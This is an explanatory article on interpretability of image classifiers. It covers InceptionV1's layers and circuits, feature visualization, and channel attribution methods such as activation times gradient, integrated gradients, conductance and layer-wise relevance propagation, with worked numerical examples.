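# Channel attribution and visual circuits in image networks

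## InceptionV1, its channels and what a circuit is

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as Labrador retriever or sports car. The network computes these scores using layers of learned detectors, which researchers call channels. Training produces the channels by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the scores are correct on a large collection of labelled photographs, without anyone specifying what a given channel should respond to.

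Two lines of research try to explain how a trained image network works. Channel attribution scores each channel by how much it contributed to the network's output on a particular picture. Circuit analysis tries to work out from the weights how the network builds one detector out of earlier ones. Chris Olah and his collaborators, first at Google and then at OpenAI, did much of the founding work on both, mostly on a single network, InceptionV1.

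### The network and its layers

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described InceptionV1 in *Going deeper with convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet, which was also their team's name in that year's ImageNet challenge. Programs in the challenge had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The team won by averaging the outputs of seven versions of the network over many crops of each picture. The right category was missing from the five best guesses on 6.67% of the test pictures. A single copy given a single crop missed on 10.07%, which is the fairer figure for the network that later researchers studied. It has 22 layers with weights and about 6.8 million weights in total, based on adding up the figures in the paper's table.

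A picture enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers at each, for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the block of numbers it receives into another block of the same kind. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe it as a cube: two axes give the position in the picture and the third gives the channel. The layer mixed3b, for example, outputs a block of 28 × 28 × 480, so there are 784 positions and 480 numbers at each of them. One such number is an activation. Hold the channel fixed and what remains is a 28 × 28 map of where in the picture that detector responded. Hold the position fixed instead and what remains is a list of how strongly all 480 detectors responded at that spot. The network runs the same detectors at every position, so a channel that responds to floppy ears does so wherever in the frame the ear happens to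 be. (Many articles say "neuron" where they mean a whole channel.)

The circuits literature has its own names for the layers. Matched to the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give, they run as follows.

| Layer | Positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
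| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

The grid shrinks because the network occasionally applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the 49 remaining positions. A final set of weights turns those 1,024 averages into 1,000 logits, one score per category, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

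### How one layer computes a channel

The operation that leads from one layer to the next is a convolution followed by a ReLU. To get the value of output channel k at position (x, y), the network looks at a small patch of the earlier layer around that position, multiplies every activation in the patch by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant b:

pre-activation(x, y, k) = b(k) + Σ W(i, j, c, k) · a(x + i, y + j, c)

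activation(x, y, k) = max(0, pre-activation(x, y, k))

The sum runs over the offsets i and j within the patch and over all the input channels c. The second line is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if one input channel has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −1, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. If the second channel's activation were 0, the output would be 1. The ReLUs and the pooling cause most of the difficulty of attribution. Without them, the whole stack of layers would nearly collapse into one large weighted sum, and each channel's contribution to a logit would be simple to calculate.

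The weights W between two layers form an array with four axes. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives these as relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. For a single pair of input and output channels, the array reduces to a small grid, which is five by five for a 5 × 5 convolution. A positive weight in the grid means that activity in the input channel at that offset excites the output channel, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the output channel. For example, if an output channel responds to cars, its grid for a wheel channel will probably have positive weights along the bottom.

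Each mixed layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches, which use 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions or pooling, and the network stacks their outputs into one block. Large convolutions over many channels need a lot of computation, so the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 branches begin with a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. In the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, the 256 channels of mixed3a are first reduced to 32, from which the branch computes its 96 output channels. This takes about 85,000 weights, where a direct connection would need about 614,000. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the circuits programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the result as one connection from mixed3a to mixed3b. This skips a ReLU, as they note, so even the weights in the simplest published diagrams sometimes only approximate what the network does.

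### Two ways to label a channel

Researchers can interpret a grid of weights between channel 112 and channel 342 only once they know what the two channels respond to. They usually find this out by optimising an artificial image and by searching through real ones.

The artificial image is a feature visualization. To make one, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and compute the gradient, which is how the channel's activation would change with a small change to each pixel. They nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, then repeat both steps many times. The target can be the channel's activation at a single position or over the whole grid. Most of their images use the whole grid. The same procedure works on a logit or any weighted mixture of channels.

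Optimizing an image to excite a channel, without other constraints, fills it with fine, meaningless texture that excites the channel strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not fully understand why, but they suspect that pooling and the convolutions that skip positions put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Their remedies all restrict the image. A penalty or a blur suppresses fine detail but also removes some real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step favors only patterns that still excite the channel after such changes. A learned model of natural pictures can keep the result realistic, but then it is hard to tell what came from the channel and what came from the model.

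The other method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and pick those that activate the channel most. These dataset examples can also include photographs that activate it only moderately. They cannot separate the cause of a response from whatever usually accompanies it. Optimisation is better at that, since everything in the final image got there by raising the activation, but it tends to give one extreme example and hide the rest. A channel in mixed4a (unit 143) shows how the two methods correct each other. The plain optimised image has eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images at once and added a term that pushed them apart, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with roughly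 the colour and texture of dog fur.

Voss and colleagues compare a feature visualization to a variable name that a programmer assigns while reverse-engineering a compiled program. A visualization seems to deserve about as much trust as such a name, which is useful but can be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) have since built circuits that make feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns.

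### Feature, direction, circuit

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that turns a picture into one number. A meaningful feature genuinely responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In ordinary use, "feature" means the property itself.

A direction is a weighted combination of the channels in one layer. The simplest direction is a single channel, with a weight of one on that channel and zero on the others. Some channels respond to several unrelated things, so a combination of channels may be a cleaner unit of analysis. There is some evidence that single channels are still a good place to start. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single channels do. They also optimised an image for the sum of a black-and-white channel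 and a mosaic channel, which produced a black-and-white mosaic.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are channels or directions and whose edges are the weights between them in adjacent layers. In a convolutional network, each edge is therefore one of the small grids described above. An edge between two directions combines the weights between individual channels in the proportions that the directions specify. Olah and colleagues often study circuits of fewer than a dozen features, and they openly acknowledge that their diagrams leave out many smaller connections. The definition doesn't limit what a researcher may leave out, so a circuit can account for very little of what its last channel does. Researchers therefore need separate tests of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the network computes.

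### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The essay makes three claims about neural networks, which its authors call speculative. They compare these to the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. They argue that a strong statement is worth making even if it may be false.

Olah and colleagues claim that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. This was contested in 2020. They cite work suggesting that image networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns that people cannot see, and other work suggesting that channels which look interpretable may have been misread. However, thousands of hours spent studying individual channels led them to think that the typical channel,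 or in some cases another direction, is understandable, though they do not say that every channel is.

The claim about circuits is that weights join features into structures that people can also study and understand. Each channel is a weighted sum of channels in the previous layer, followed by a ReLU, so a researcher who understands the features in both layers should also be able to make sense of the weights between them. Olah and colleagues report that they expected something messy but found structure, often with symmetry.

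*Zoom In* states the universality claim as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The paper describes its evidence for this as only anecdotal, drawn from a few low-level features that turned up in several networks. It also says that the programme could survive if the claim proved false, but researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of important models and start afresh with each new one. If the claim is true, they might compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

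In 2020 people judged interpretability work largely by whether it was useful, through benchmarks or user studies. Olah and colleagues thought one reason was that true general statements about a whole network are very hard to make, or even to formulate. A circuit of a few channels is small enough to make such statements about. Anyone who says they understand it should be able to predict what will change when they edit a particular weight, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. For a very small circuit, whether a statement is true becomes a mathematical question. Olah and colleagues accept that these statements cover far less than the model's behaviour, but they hope that with enough effort researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits.

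The first half of this is convincing because editing a weight is a real test, and few explanations of neural networks had been put to one. The second half was still a hope when it was written. A correct account of twelve channels leaves thousands unexplained, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the rest will be as tidy as the ones selected for the account.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) for their 2018 article because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. InceptionV1 is therefore a favourable case, and results from it need checking in other networks before they can be generalised.

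### From Google to language models

In a Google blog post accompanying *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) trace the research programme back to 2015, when early attempts to visualise what a network responds to produced the psychedelic images that became known as DeepDream. *Feature Visualization* followed in 2017 and *Building Blocks* in March 2018. Both appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah had co-founded for interactive articles.

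In 2018 Olah also began trying to explain channels by their weights. By his own account, he worked at Google Brain and later led interpretability research at OpenAI, where the Clarity team turned these attempts into a programme. According to the notes at the end of *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh found the first recurring pattern, the use of negative weights to make a channel more specialised. Nick Cammarata moved on to larger and deeper circuits and made the detailed study of curve detectors, and Ludwig Schubert analysed the channels that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. *Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 as the first in a thread of short articles in Distill, with an open chat where outsiders could comment and join in.

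The thread ran until April 2021, according to the dates on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where its successor appears. That July, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, citing burnout among its volunteer editors. Olah had by then co-founded Anthropic, an AI company, where the work continued on language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the Distill thread as a previous project on vision and say that transformers, the type of network behind language models, require a rather different approach from the one used for InceptionV1. Olah and Shan Carter, two of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, also helped trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial language models, in work reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In June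 2026, Fortune (2026) still described Olah as the company's interpretability research lead.

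## Channel attribution by activation times gradient

A channel can respond strongly to a picture without affecting the category the network chooses. In a photograph of a Labrador retriever on a lawn, InceptionV1 may detect the grass as clearly as the ears. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates how much each channel raised or lowered the Labrador score by multiplying each of its activations by a gradient and adding up the products.

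Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues describe multiplying activation by gradient as a fairly simple method. Their article was about ways to display the inside of a network, and they wrote that essentially any other attribution technique could replace this one. They also suspected that none of the existing techniques was quite right.

### The score as a linear approximation

Fix the picture, pick a layer, and treat the logit z of a category as a function of that layer's activations. The gradient ∂z/∂a(x, y, c) is the rate at which z rises as the activation of channel c at position (x, y) rises. If the activations change by small amounts δ, the logit becomes approximately

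z(a + δ) ≈ z(a) + Σ δ(x, y, c) · ∂z/∂a(x, y, c)

This treats everything above the layer as a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes at this picture. Now switch channel c off, so that δ equals −a(x, y, c) at every position of that channel and zero everywhere else. The formula then predicts that the logit will fall by

score(c) = Σ a(x, y, c) · ∂z/∂a(x, y, c)

where the sum runs over positions. This is the channel's attribution. A positive score means that the channel supported the category, and a negative score means that it counted against it.

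Switching a channel off is usually a large change, and the approximation is only reliable for small ones. The score is therefore best treated as an estimate of the result of an ablation, in which a researcher sets the channel to zero and measures the drop. Computing the scores takes little compute because one backward pass yields the gradient for every activation in the layer, so all 528 channels of mixed4d can be scored at once. The formula also extends to any mixture of channels, whose score is the dot product of its activations and the gradient.

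Activation times gradient uses the slope at a single point, which can be erratic. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as prone to noisy fluctuations and mostly uses integrated gradients, which averages the slope over a series of inputs. The slope can also be misleadingly flat. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tracked 30 pictures through Inception and found that scaling a picture down to about 60% left the direction of its mixed5b activations almost unchanged.

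### What the sum over positions hides

Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, one for floppy ears and one for grass, and the logit is for Labrador retriever.

| Channel | Position | Activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | left | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Floppy ear | right | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Grass | left | 3.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Grass | right | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

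The floppy-ear channel scores 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. The grass channel has twice as much total activation but scores −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, the same as a channel that never fired. But by the linear estimate, erasing the grass on the right would lower the logit by 0.3, and erasing the grass on the left would raise it by 0.3. The gradients at the two patches can differ because later layers combine grass with whatever surrounds it.

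This kind of cancellation seems to be common in early layers. Melander and colleagues attributed the top logit of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, to its hidden channels on 50,000 photographs, and summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In the earlier layers the two sums were highly correlated, so a channel with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. The correlation weakened with depth. They used a different network and integrated gradients, so the result applies only loosely to InceptionV1, but it suggests that a channel score near zero is less informative in mixed3a than in mixed5a. Reporting the two sums separately is an easy remedy. The grass channel would get +0.3 and −0.3, which would distinguish it from an idle channel.

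### Positions or channels

We can instead sum the same four products over channels at each position. The left position then scores 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the right position scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The total is still 1.3, but these scores form a heat map, usually called a saliency map, which shows where the evidence was but not whether it came from ears or grass.

Most saliency maps assign scores to pixels. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought pixels were a poor choice because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness or contrast. They instead used positions in a hidden layer, where they could ask whether a detected idea such as "floppy ear" mattered. They computed the attribution of each position to all 1,000 categories, then compressed these scores so that one map could show several categories together.

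The order of operations affects these maps. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a widely used method, averages each channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations. In the example, the floppy-ear gradients average to 0.4 and the grass gradients to 0, so the grass channel contributes nothing and the map changes from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues for multiplying position by position before summing over channels, which keeps the 0.7 and 0.6.

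### The Labrador retriever, layer by layer

The article's running example is a picture that the network classifies as a Labrador retriever. Attribution from the Labrador logit to a hidden layer ranks that layer's channels, and the interface shows a feature visualization of each top channel instead of its number. One of the channels that supported the Labrador classification detects floppy ears. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the ear's droop and length and in what surrounds it, so the evidence from one pair of ears may be split among several channels.

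The same formula can show what made the floppy-ear channel fire if a quantity from a hidden layer replaces the logit. One could compute the gradient of the floppy-ear channel's activation with respect to the activations of an earlier layer, multiply the gradient by those activations, and sum over positions. In the interface, clicking on a channel shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it most supported. Similarly, pointing at a position in one layer highlights the related positions in the other layers.

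Pointing at a channel also brings up a heat map of where it was active. This helps connect the "what" of channel attribution to the "where" of a saliency map, but the heat map shows only activations, not the gradient. For the grass channel in the example above, it would show two equally bright patches without indicating that their contributions had opposite signs.

Tracing the Labrador logit back to the floppy-ear channel, and from there to shapes detected in earlier layers, plausibly explains the classification. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues do not report turning off the floppy-ear channel to see whether the Labrador score fell, so the explanation remains a prediction of what that test would show.

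### The changed gradient for max pooling

The article does not use the network's true gradient for attribution to positions because of max pooling. In each pooling window, the whole gradient goes back to the position with the largest value and a close runner-up gets none, which makes the resulting maps speckled.

If a max-pooling window has activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and receives a gradient of 1 from the layer above, the true gradient for the four positions is 1, 0, 0 and 0. The article's replacement shares the gradient in proportion to the activations, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A checkerboard pattern remains because InceptionV1's pooling windows overlap, so some positions fall into more windows than others. The article cancels this pattern in a separate step.

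The replacement changes the amounts as well as their locations. With the true gradient, the products of activation and gradient add up to 4, the value the pooling layer passed on, but with the shared gradient they add up to 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 3. Attribution to channels needs the change less, because a sum over positions hardly depends on which of two nearly equal neighbours gets the credit. The published code for scoring groups of channels in Lucid, the team's software library, keeps the true gradient.

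Later work supports the diagnosis. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, measured how much fine-grained noise the gradient picks up as it passes back through ResNet50 and VGG16. The noise jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained ResNet50, and was much lower when they replaced max pooling with average pooling. They also found that filtering out the noise barely worsened the gradient's predictions of how the output responds to small changes, which is a good reason to regard the speckle as an artefact.

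It is harder to tell whether a map made with a substitute gradient still describes the original network. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues raise this doubt about a related fix for convolutions that skip positions. They checked it by also changing the forward computation to match, which made the smoother gradient the true gradient of a slightly different network. Accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 73.00% for ResNet50, but from 73.29% to 53.25% for ResNet34. The smooth map for ResNet34 therefore belongs to a network that behaves quite differently from the original. The 2018 article includes no such check for its pooling change.

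### Where the score is exact

When a single convolution joins two layers, activation times gradient gives exact scores for a pre-activation. A pre-activation is a weighted sum of input activations plus a bias, so its gradient with respect to an input activation is the weight between them, whatever the image. Each score is therefore the activation times that weight, and the scores add up to the pre-activation minus the bias.

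The ReLU that follows can hide these contributions. Suppose two inputs score 1 and −3 for a pre-activation and the bias is zero. The pre-activation is then −2, where the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so attribution to the activation gives both inputs a score of 0. The second input kept the channel from activating, but only attribution to the pre-activation shows this.

The step between neighbouring mixed layers in InceptionV1 is not quite linear, though the article describes it as "essentially linear". The larger branches contain an extra convolution and ReLU, so the score is exact only through the branch that consists of a single 1 × 1 convolution.

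Attribution is also exact for the last step, from mixed5b to the logits. *Grad-CAM* proves that the gradient equals the weight, up to a constant factor, in networks that end in averaging and a single set of weights, as InceptionV1 does. Each channel's score is its average activation times its weight for the category, and the scores sum to the logit minus a bias. Each channel's gradient is the same at all 49 positions and activations are never negative, so the cancellation in the grass example cannot occur.

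In earlier layers, the gradient is a product of weight matrices with a ReLU mask between each pair (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019). The mask is 1 for every unit that is active on this picture and 0 for the rest. As long as no mask changes and each pooling window takes its maximum from the same position, the network above the layer is one weighted sum. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) shows that the scores then add up exactly to the logit when the bias terms from all the layers above are included.

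A channel's score can differ from the effect of removing the channel, because removing it can change the masks. Suppose the channel's activation is a = 3 and a later unit outputs max(0, a − 1). The output is 2 and the slope is 1, so the score is 3 × 1 = 3. Setting a to 0 lowers the output by only 2, because the ReLU's output stays at 0 once a falls to 1. Every ReLU between the channel and the logit can introduce such an error, and the errors may add up or cancel.

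### Grouping channels to keep the result readable

Even a correct list of 528 scores is hard to use. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each have a slight effect. Scoring each activation separately would avoid the losses from summing, but mixed4d has 103,488 activations.

They use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find a few groups for each picture. They first flatten the layer's block of activations into a table with one row per position and one column per channel (196 rows and 528 columns for mixed4d). NMF approximates this table as a sum of the groups. Each group has a map of how strongly it is present at each position and a recipe of how much of each channel it contains, and neither may include negative numbers. Multiplying a map by its recipe gives the group's share of every activation. To score the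 group for a category, they multiply each share by the corresponding gradient and add up the results.

The notebook in Lucid runs this on a picture of a dog and a cat, with six groups in mixed4d. It lists the groups from left to right by where each one peaks in the picture.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
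| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 supply most of the support for the Labrador, and groups 5 and 6 favour the cat. Groups 3 and 4 show why it is risky to look at one category alone. Group 4 raises both logits by almost the same amount, so it barely affects the choice between them. Group 3 lowers the Labrador's logit but lowers the cat's by more, which gives the Labrador a net gain of 0.78. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out, adding the same function of the image to every logit can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the network's loss. Attributing the difference between two logits is therefore a safer way to explain why a network scored one category above another.

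The groups make the picture much easier to read but less accurate. They only approximate the activations, and the part they miss gets no score. Standard NMF minimises the squared error in the activations, so it may drop a weak activation even if the logit is very sensitive to it. A group can also hide opposite effects, just as a channel can. Each photograph has its own groups, and group 1 here has no counterpart in the next one, so it is hard to generalise about the network from them.

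The ban on negative numbers also makes the approximation less efficient. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues accepted this because, in their experience, the resulting groups seemed more independent and meaningful, though they did not measure this. They also tried to make the groups in one layer fit those in the next by splitting each activation according to its attribution to the later groups, but said they were not confident in the formula.

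They noted that one could factorise the attributions instead of the activations to find out what caused the output. Melander and colleagues have since done something close to this in ResNet-50. They summed contributions by channel and trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild them from a set of patterns, which they call modes, shared across all 50,000 pictures. These modes matched the image categories better than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers. The reconstruction accounted for about 85% of the variance on average.

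### Dependence on the path

The article's closing discussion raises a more basic doubt about whether a channel's contribution is well defined when channels interact. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, p + q − 1), and p and q are both 1, so the output is 1. If both start at 0 and p is switched on first, the output stays at 0 until q is switched on, so q seems to deserve all the credit. In the opposite order, p gets all of it. Attribution that varies with the order is "path-dependent". Activation times gradient avoids choosing an order by using only the slope at the end point, where p and q each score 1. Their scores add up to 2, and the bias of −1 accounts for the difference from the output of 1.

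Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable, and that this might cast doubt on the whole idea. They suggested that an interface could show how much each score depends on the path, but they did not believe path-dependence was a dominating concern for the attributions they used. For adjacent layers, their mathematical reason was that the step between them is nearly linear. This reason holds up well, with the reservation about the extra ReLUs inside the mixed layers.

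For layers further apart, they reported from experience, without publishing measurements, that attribution between high-level features near the output is much more consistent than attribution back to the input. This claim is plausible, since fewer ReLUs and pooling steps lie between mixed5a and a logit than between the pixels and a logit, and the final step from mixed5b is exact. It is less informative about mixed4d, which the article uses to compare two categories, because several mixed layers and a max-pooling step still lie above it. Consistency is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because some attribution methods produce nearly the same map after a researcher replaces some of the network's trained weights with random ones.

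## Other ways to score a channel: integrated gradients, relevance propagation and ablation

Two channels that duplicate each other can both score zero under activation times gradient, even when the network depends on the pair. Suppose a and b are the activations of two floppy-ear channels, and a later unit computes y = min(1, a + b), so it reaches its maximum as soon as there is enough evidence of an ear. A network can do this with one ReLU, by computing h = max(0, 1 − a − b) and then y = 1 − h. If a and b are both 1, then y is 1, and a slight change to either leaves it at 1, so both gradients and both scores are zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, called this problem saturation and used the same network to show that removing one input at a time fails too. Removing only a leaves the sum at 1 and y unchanged,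 even though removing both inputs reduces y to 0.

Integrated gradients deals with this by raising both inputs gradually from zero and averaging the gradient along the way. If a and b both equal t, then y = min(1, 2t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to a is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in a, which is 1, gives a score of 0.5. Input b gets the same score, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

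The Shapley value, from game theory, gives the same answer. An input's Shapley value is the average increase in y it causes when the inputs are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order. If a comes first, it raises y from 0 to 1 and b adds nothing. If b comes first, the reverse happens, so each input's average is 0.5.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example of min(p, q) with p = 1 and q = 3. As both inputs grow in proportion from zero, p is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to p, the input that limits it. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output needs both and rises only when the second is added. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan thought it somewhat subjective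 to prefer one result.

### Integrated gradients in a hidden layer

To score the channels of a layer, take the list h of all its activations on the picture and a second list h′ as the baseline, for example all zeros. The score of activation j for the logit z is

IG(j) = (h_j − h′_j) · ∫ ∂z/∂h_j dt, with t running from 0 to 1

where the gradient at each t is the one at the point h′ + t(h − h′). A channel's score is again the sum over its positions, so positive and negative contributions can still cancel.

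Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, take a different path to the same picture. They start from a baseline image, which can be plain black, fade the picture in, and follow what the layer does. They call the resulting score conductance:

Cond(j) = ∫ ∂z/∂h_j · dh_j/dt dt

In practice, one runs the network on versions of the picture ranging from black to full brightness. At each step, one multiplies an activation's gradient by its change since the previous step, then adds up the products. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals integrated gradients on the hidden layer along the path the activations follow as the picture brightens. This path is usually curved, because activations do not grow in proportion to brightness. A straight path may pass through combinations of activations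 that no image produces. Brightening the picture gradually avoids this problem, although very dark photographs are also unusual inputs.

Both versions satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores across a layer add up to the logit for the picture minus the logit for the baseline. Over a tiny step, the logit changes by the sum of each activation's change times its gradient, and adding up all the steps gives the whole change. With a finite number of steps, the result is approximate. In the earlier example of max(0, p + q − 1) with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. These scores add up to the output of 1, unlike those from activation times gradient. Melander and colleagues show that the two methods give the same scores if the gradient stays constant along the path and the baseline activations are zero. The methods therefore agree exactly for mixed5b in InceptionV1.

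Completeness is a weak guarantee, since giving every channel an equal share of the logit would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added other conditions, such as giving zero to an input that the function does not depend on and equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. They argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats such inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from four different sets of conditions. Other paths keep the main properties except possibly symmetry, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, so researchers still have to justify choosing the straight path.

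The choice of baseline can matter more. In the saturation example, a baseline with both inputs at 0.5 already gives y = 1. The output stays at 1 from there to the picture, so both channels score zero, and the scores are still complete because they add up to 1 − 1. On a straight path, a channel that responds to the picture exactly as it does to the baseline gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline according to what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes averaging over several baselines. With random baselines, the scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains.

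Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on InceptionV1, using about 5,500 channels from mixed3a to mixed5b. For each of 100 photographs, they picked the ten channels with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time and recorded the drop in the top logit. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with these drops. When they repeated the test with the channels that other scores ranked highest, the correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient and 0.07 for plain activation. They argued that the test favours activation times gradient because switching off one channel is close to taking a gradient. The saturation example shows that this objection is fair, but it also means that the test gives no reason to spend extra computation on integrated gradients if the goal is to predict single ablations.

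Their other results are more favourable. Switching off 3.7 channels on average was enough to change the network's prediction, and only three photographs needed more than ten. They also picked a few channels per class and trained small classifiers on those channels alone. With five channels, the classifiers averaged 69% accuracy when the channels were selected by conductance and 57% when they were selected by activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the gap was smaller, at 88% against 84%. Conductance seems to be better at finding the few channels that matter most to a whole class.

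### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts with the logit and divides it among the units below, one layer at a time. Take a unit j that has received relevance R_j from above. Each input i, with activation a_i and weight w_ij, contributed z_ij = a_i · w_ij to its pre-activation, and these contributions add up to z_j. The input then gets the share

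R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Relevance propagation splits a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 1.5 and 0.5. An input usually feeds many units, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from them. The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so a channel's score is the sum of its relevance over positions.

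Dividing by z_j produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 2 is split into shares of 60 and −58. Practical versions modify the rule to limit these values. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the unmodified rules give the same result as input times gradient, up to a scaling factor. The basic rule therefore also fails on the saturated pair. When a and b are both 1, h is 0, so y gets its value entirely from the constant and neither channel receives any relevance. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on how each network breaks the function into steps.

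An ordinary LRP heat map mixes the effects of all the channels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) separates them with one change to the backward pass. For a chosen category and channel, such as "dog" and a channel that responds to fur, the method runs LRP from the dog logit down to the fur channel's layer. There it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero, leaves the fur channel's relevance unchanged at all positions, and continues down to the pixels. The resulting map shows where in the picture the network found fur that counted towards "dog". Producing it takes about as long as one backward pass.

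The same method can link channels in two hidden layers. To find how much a lower channel contributes to a higher channel's relevance on a picture, we add up the relevance passed from the higher channel to the lower one over all positions. In VGG-16, another image classifier, Achtibat and colleagues labelled one channel "animal on branch". On a photograph of a bee-eater, channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers both contributed to that channel's relevance.

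Achtibat and colleagues also choose dataset examples by relevance, which shows what the network uses a channel for rather than only what activates it. Judging by the pictures that activated it most, one group of filters seemed to detect white strokes. The most relevant pictures showed that the network used these filters to recognize written characters, including the watermarks on photographs of safes. To check whether the network depended on the watermark, they set the 20 most relevant filters to zero one after another on one such photograph. The filters helped the prediction but were not decisive, so the network must have had other evidence for the safe. One of the filters also supported "puma" through the animal's whiskers, so permanently deleting it could harm classes that use it legitimately.

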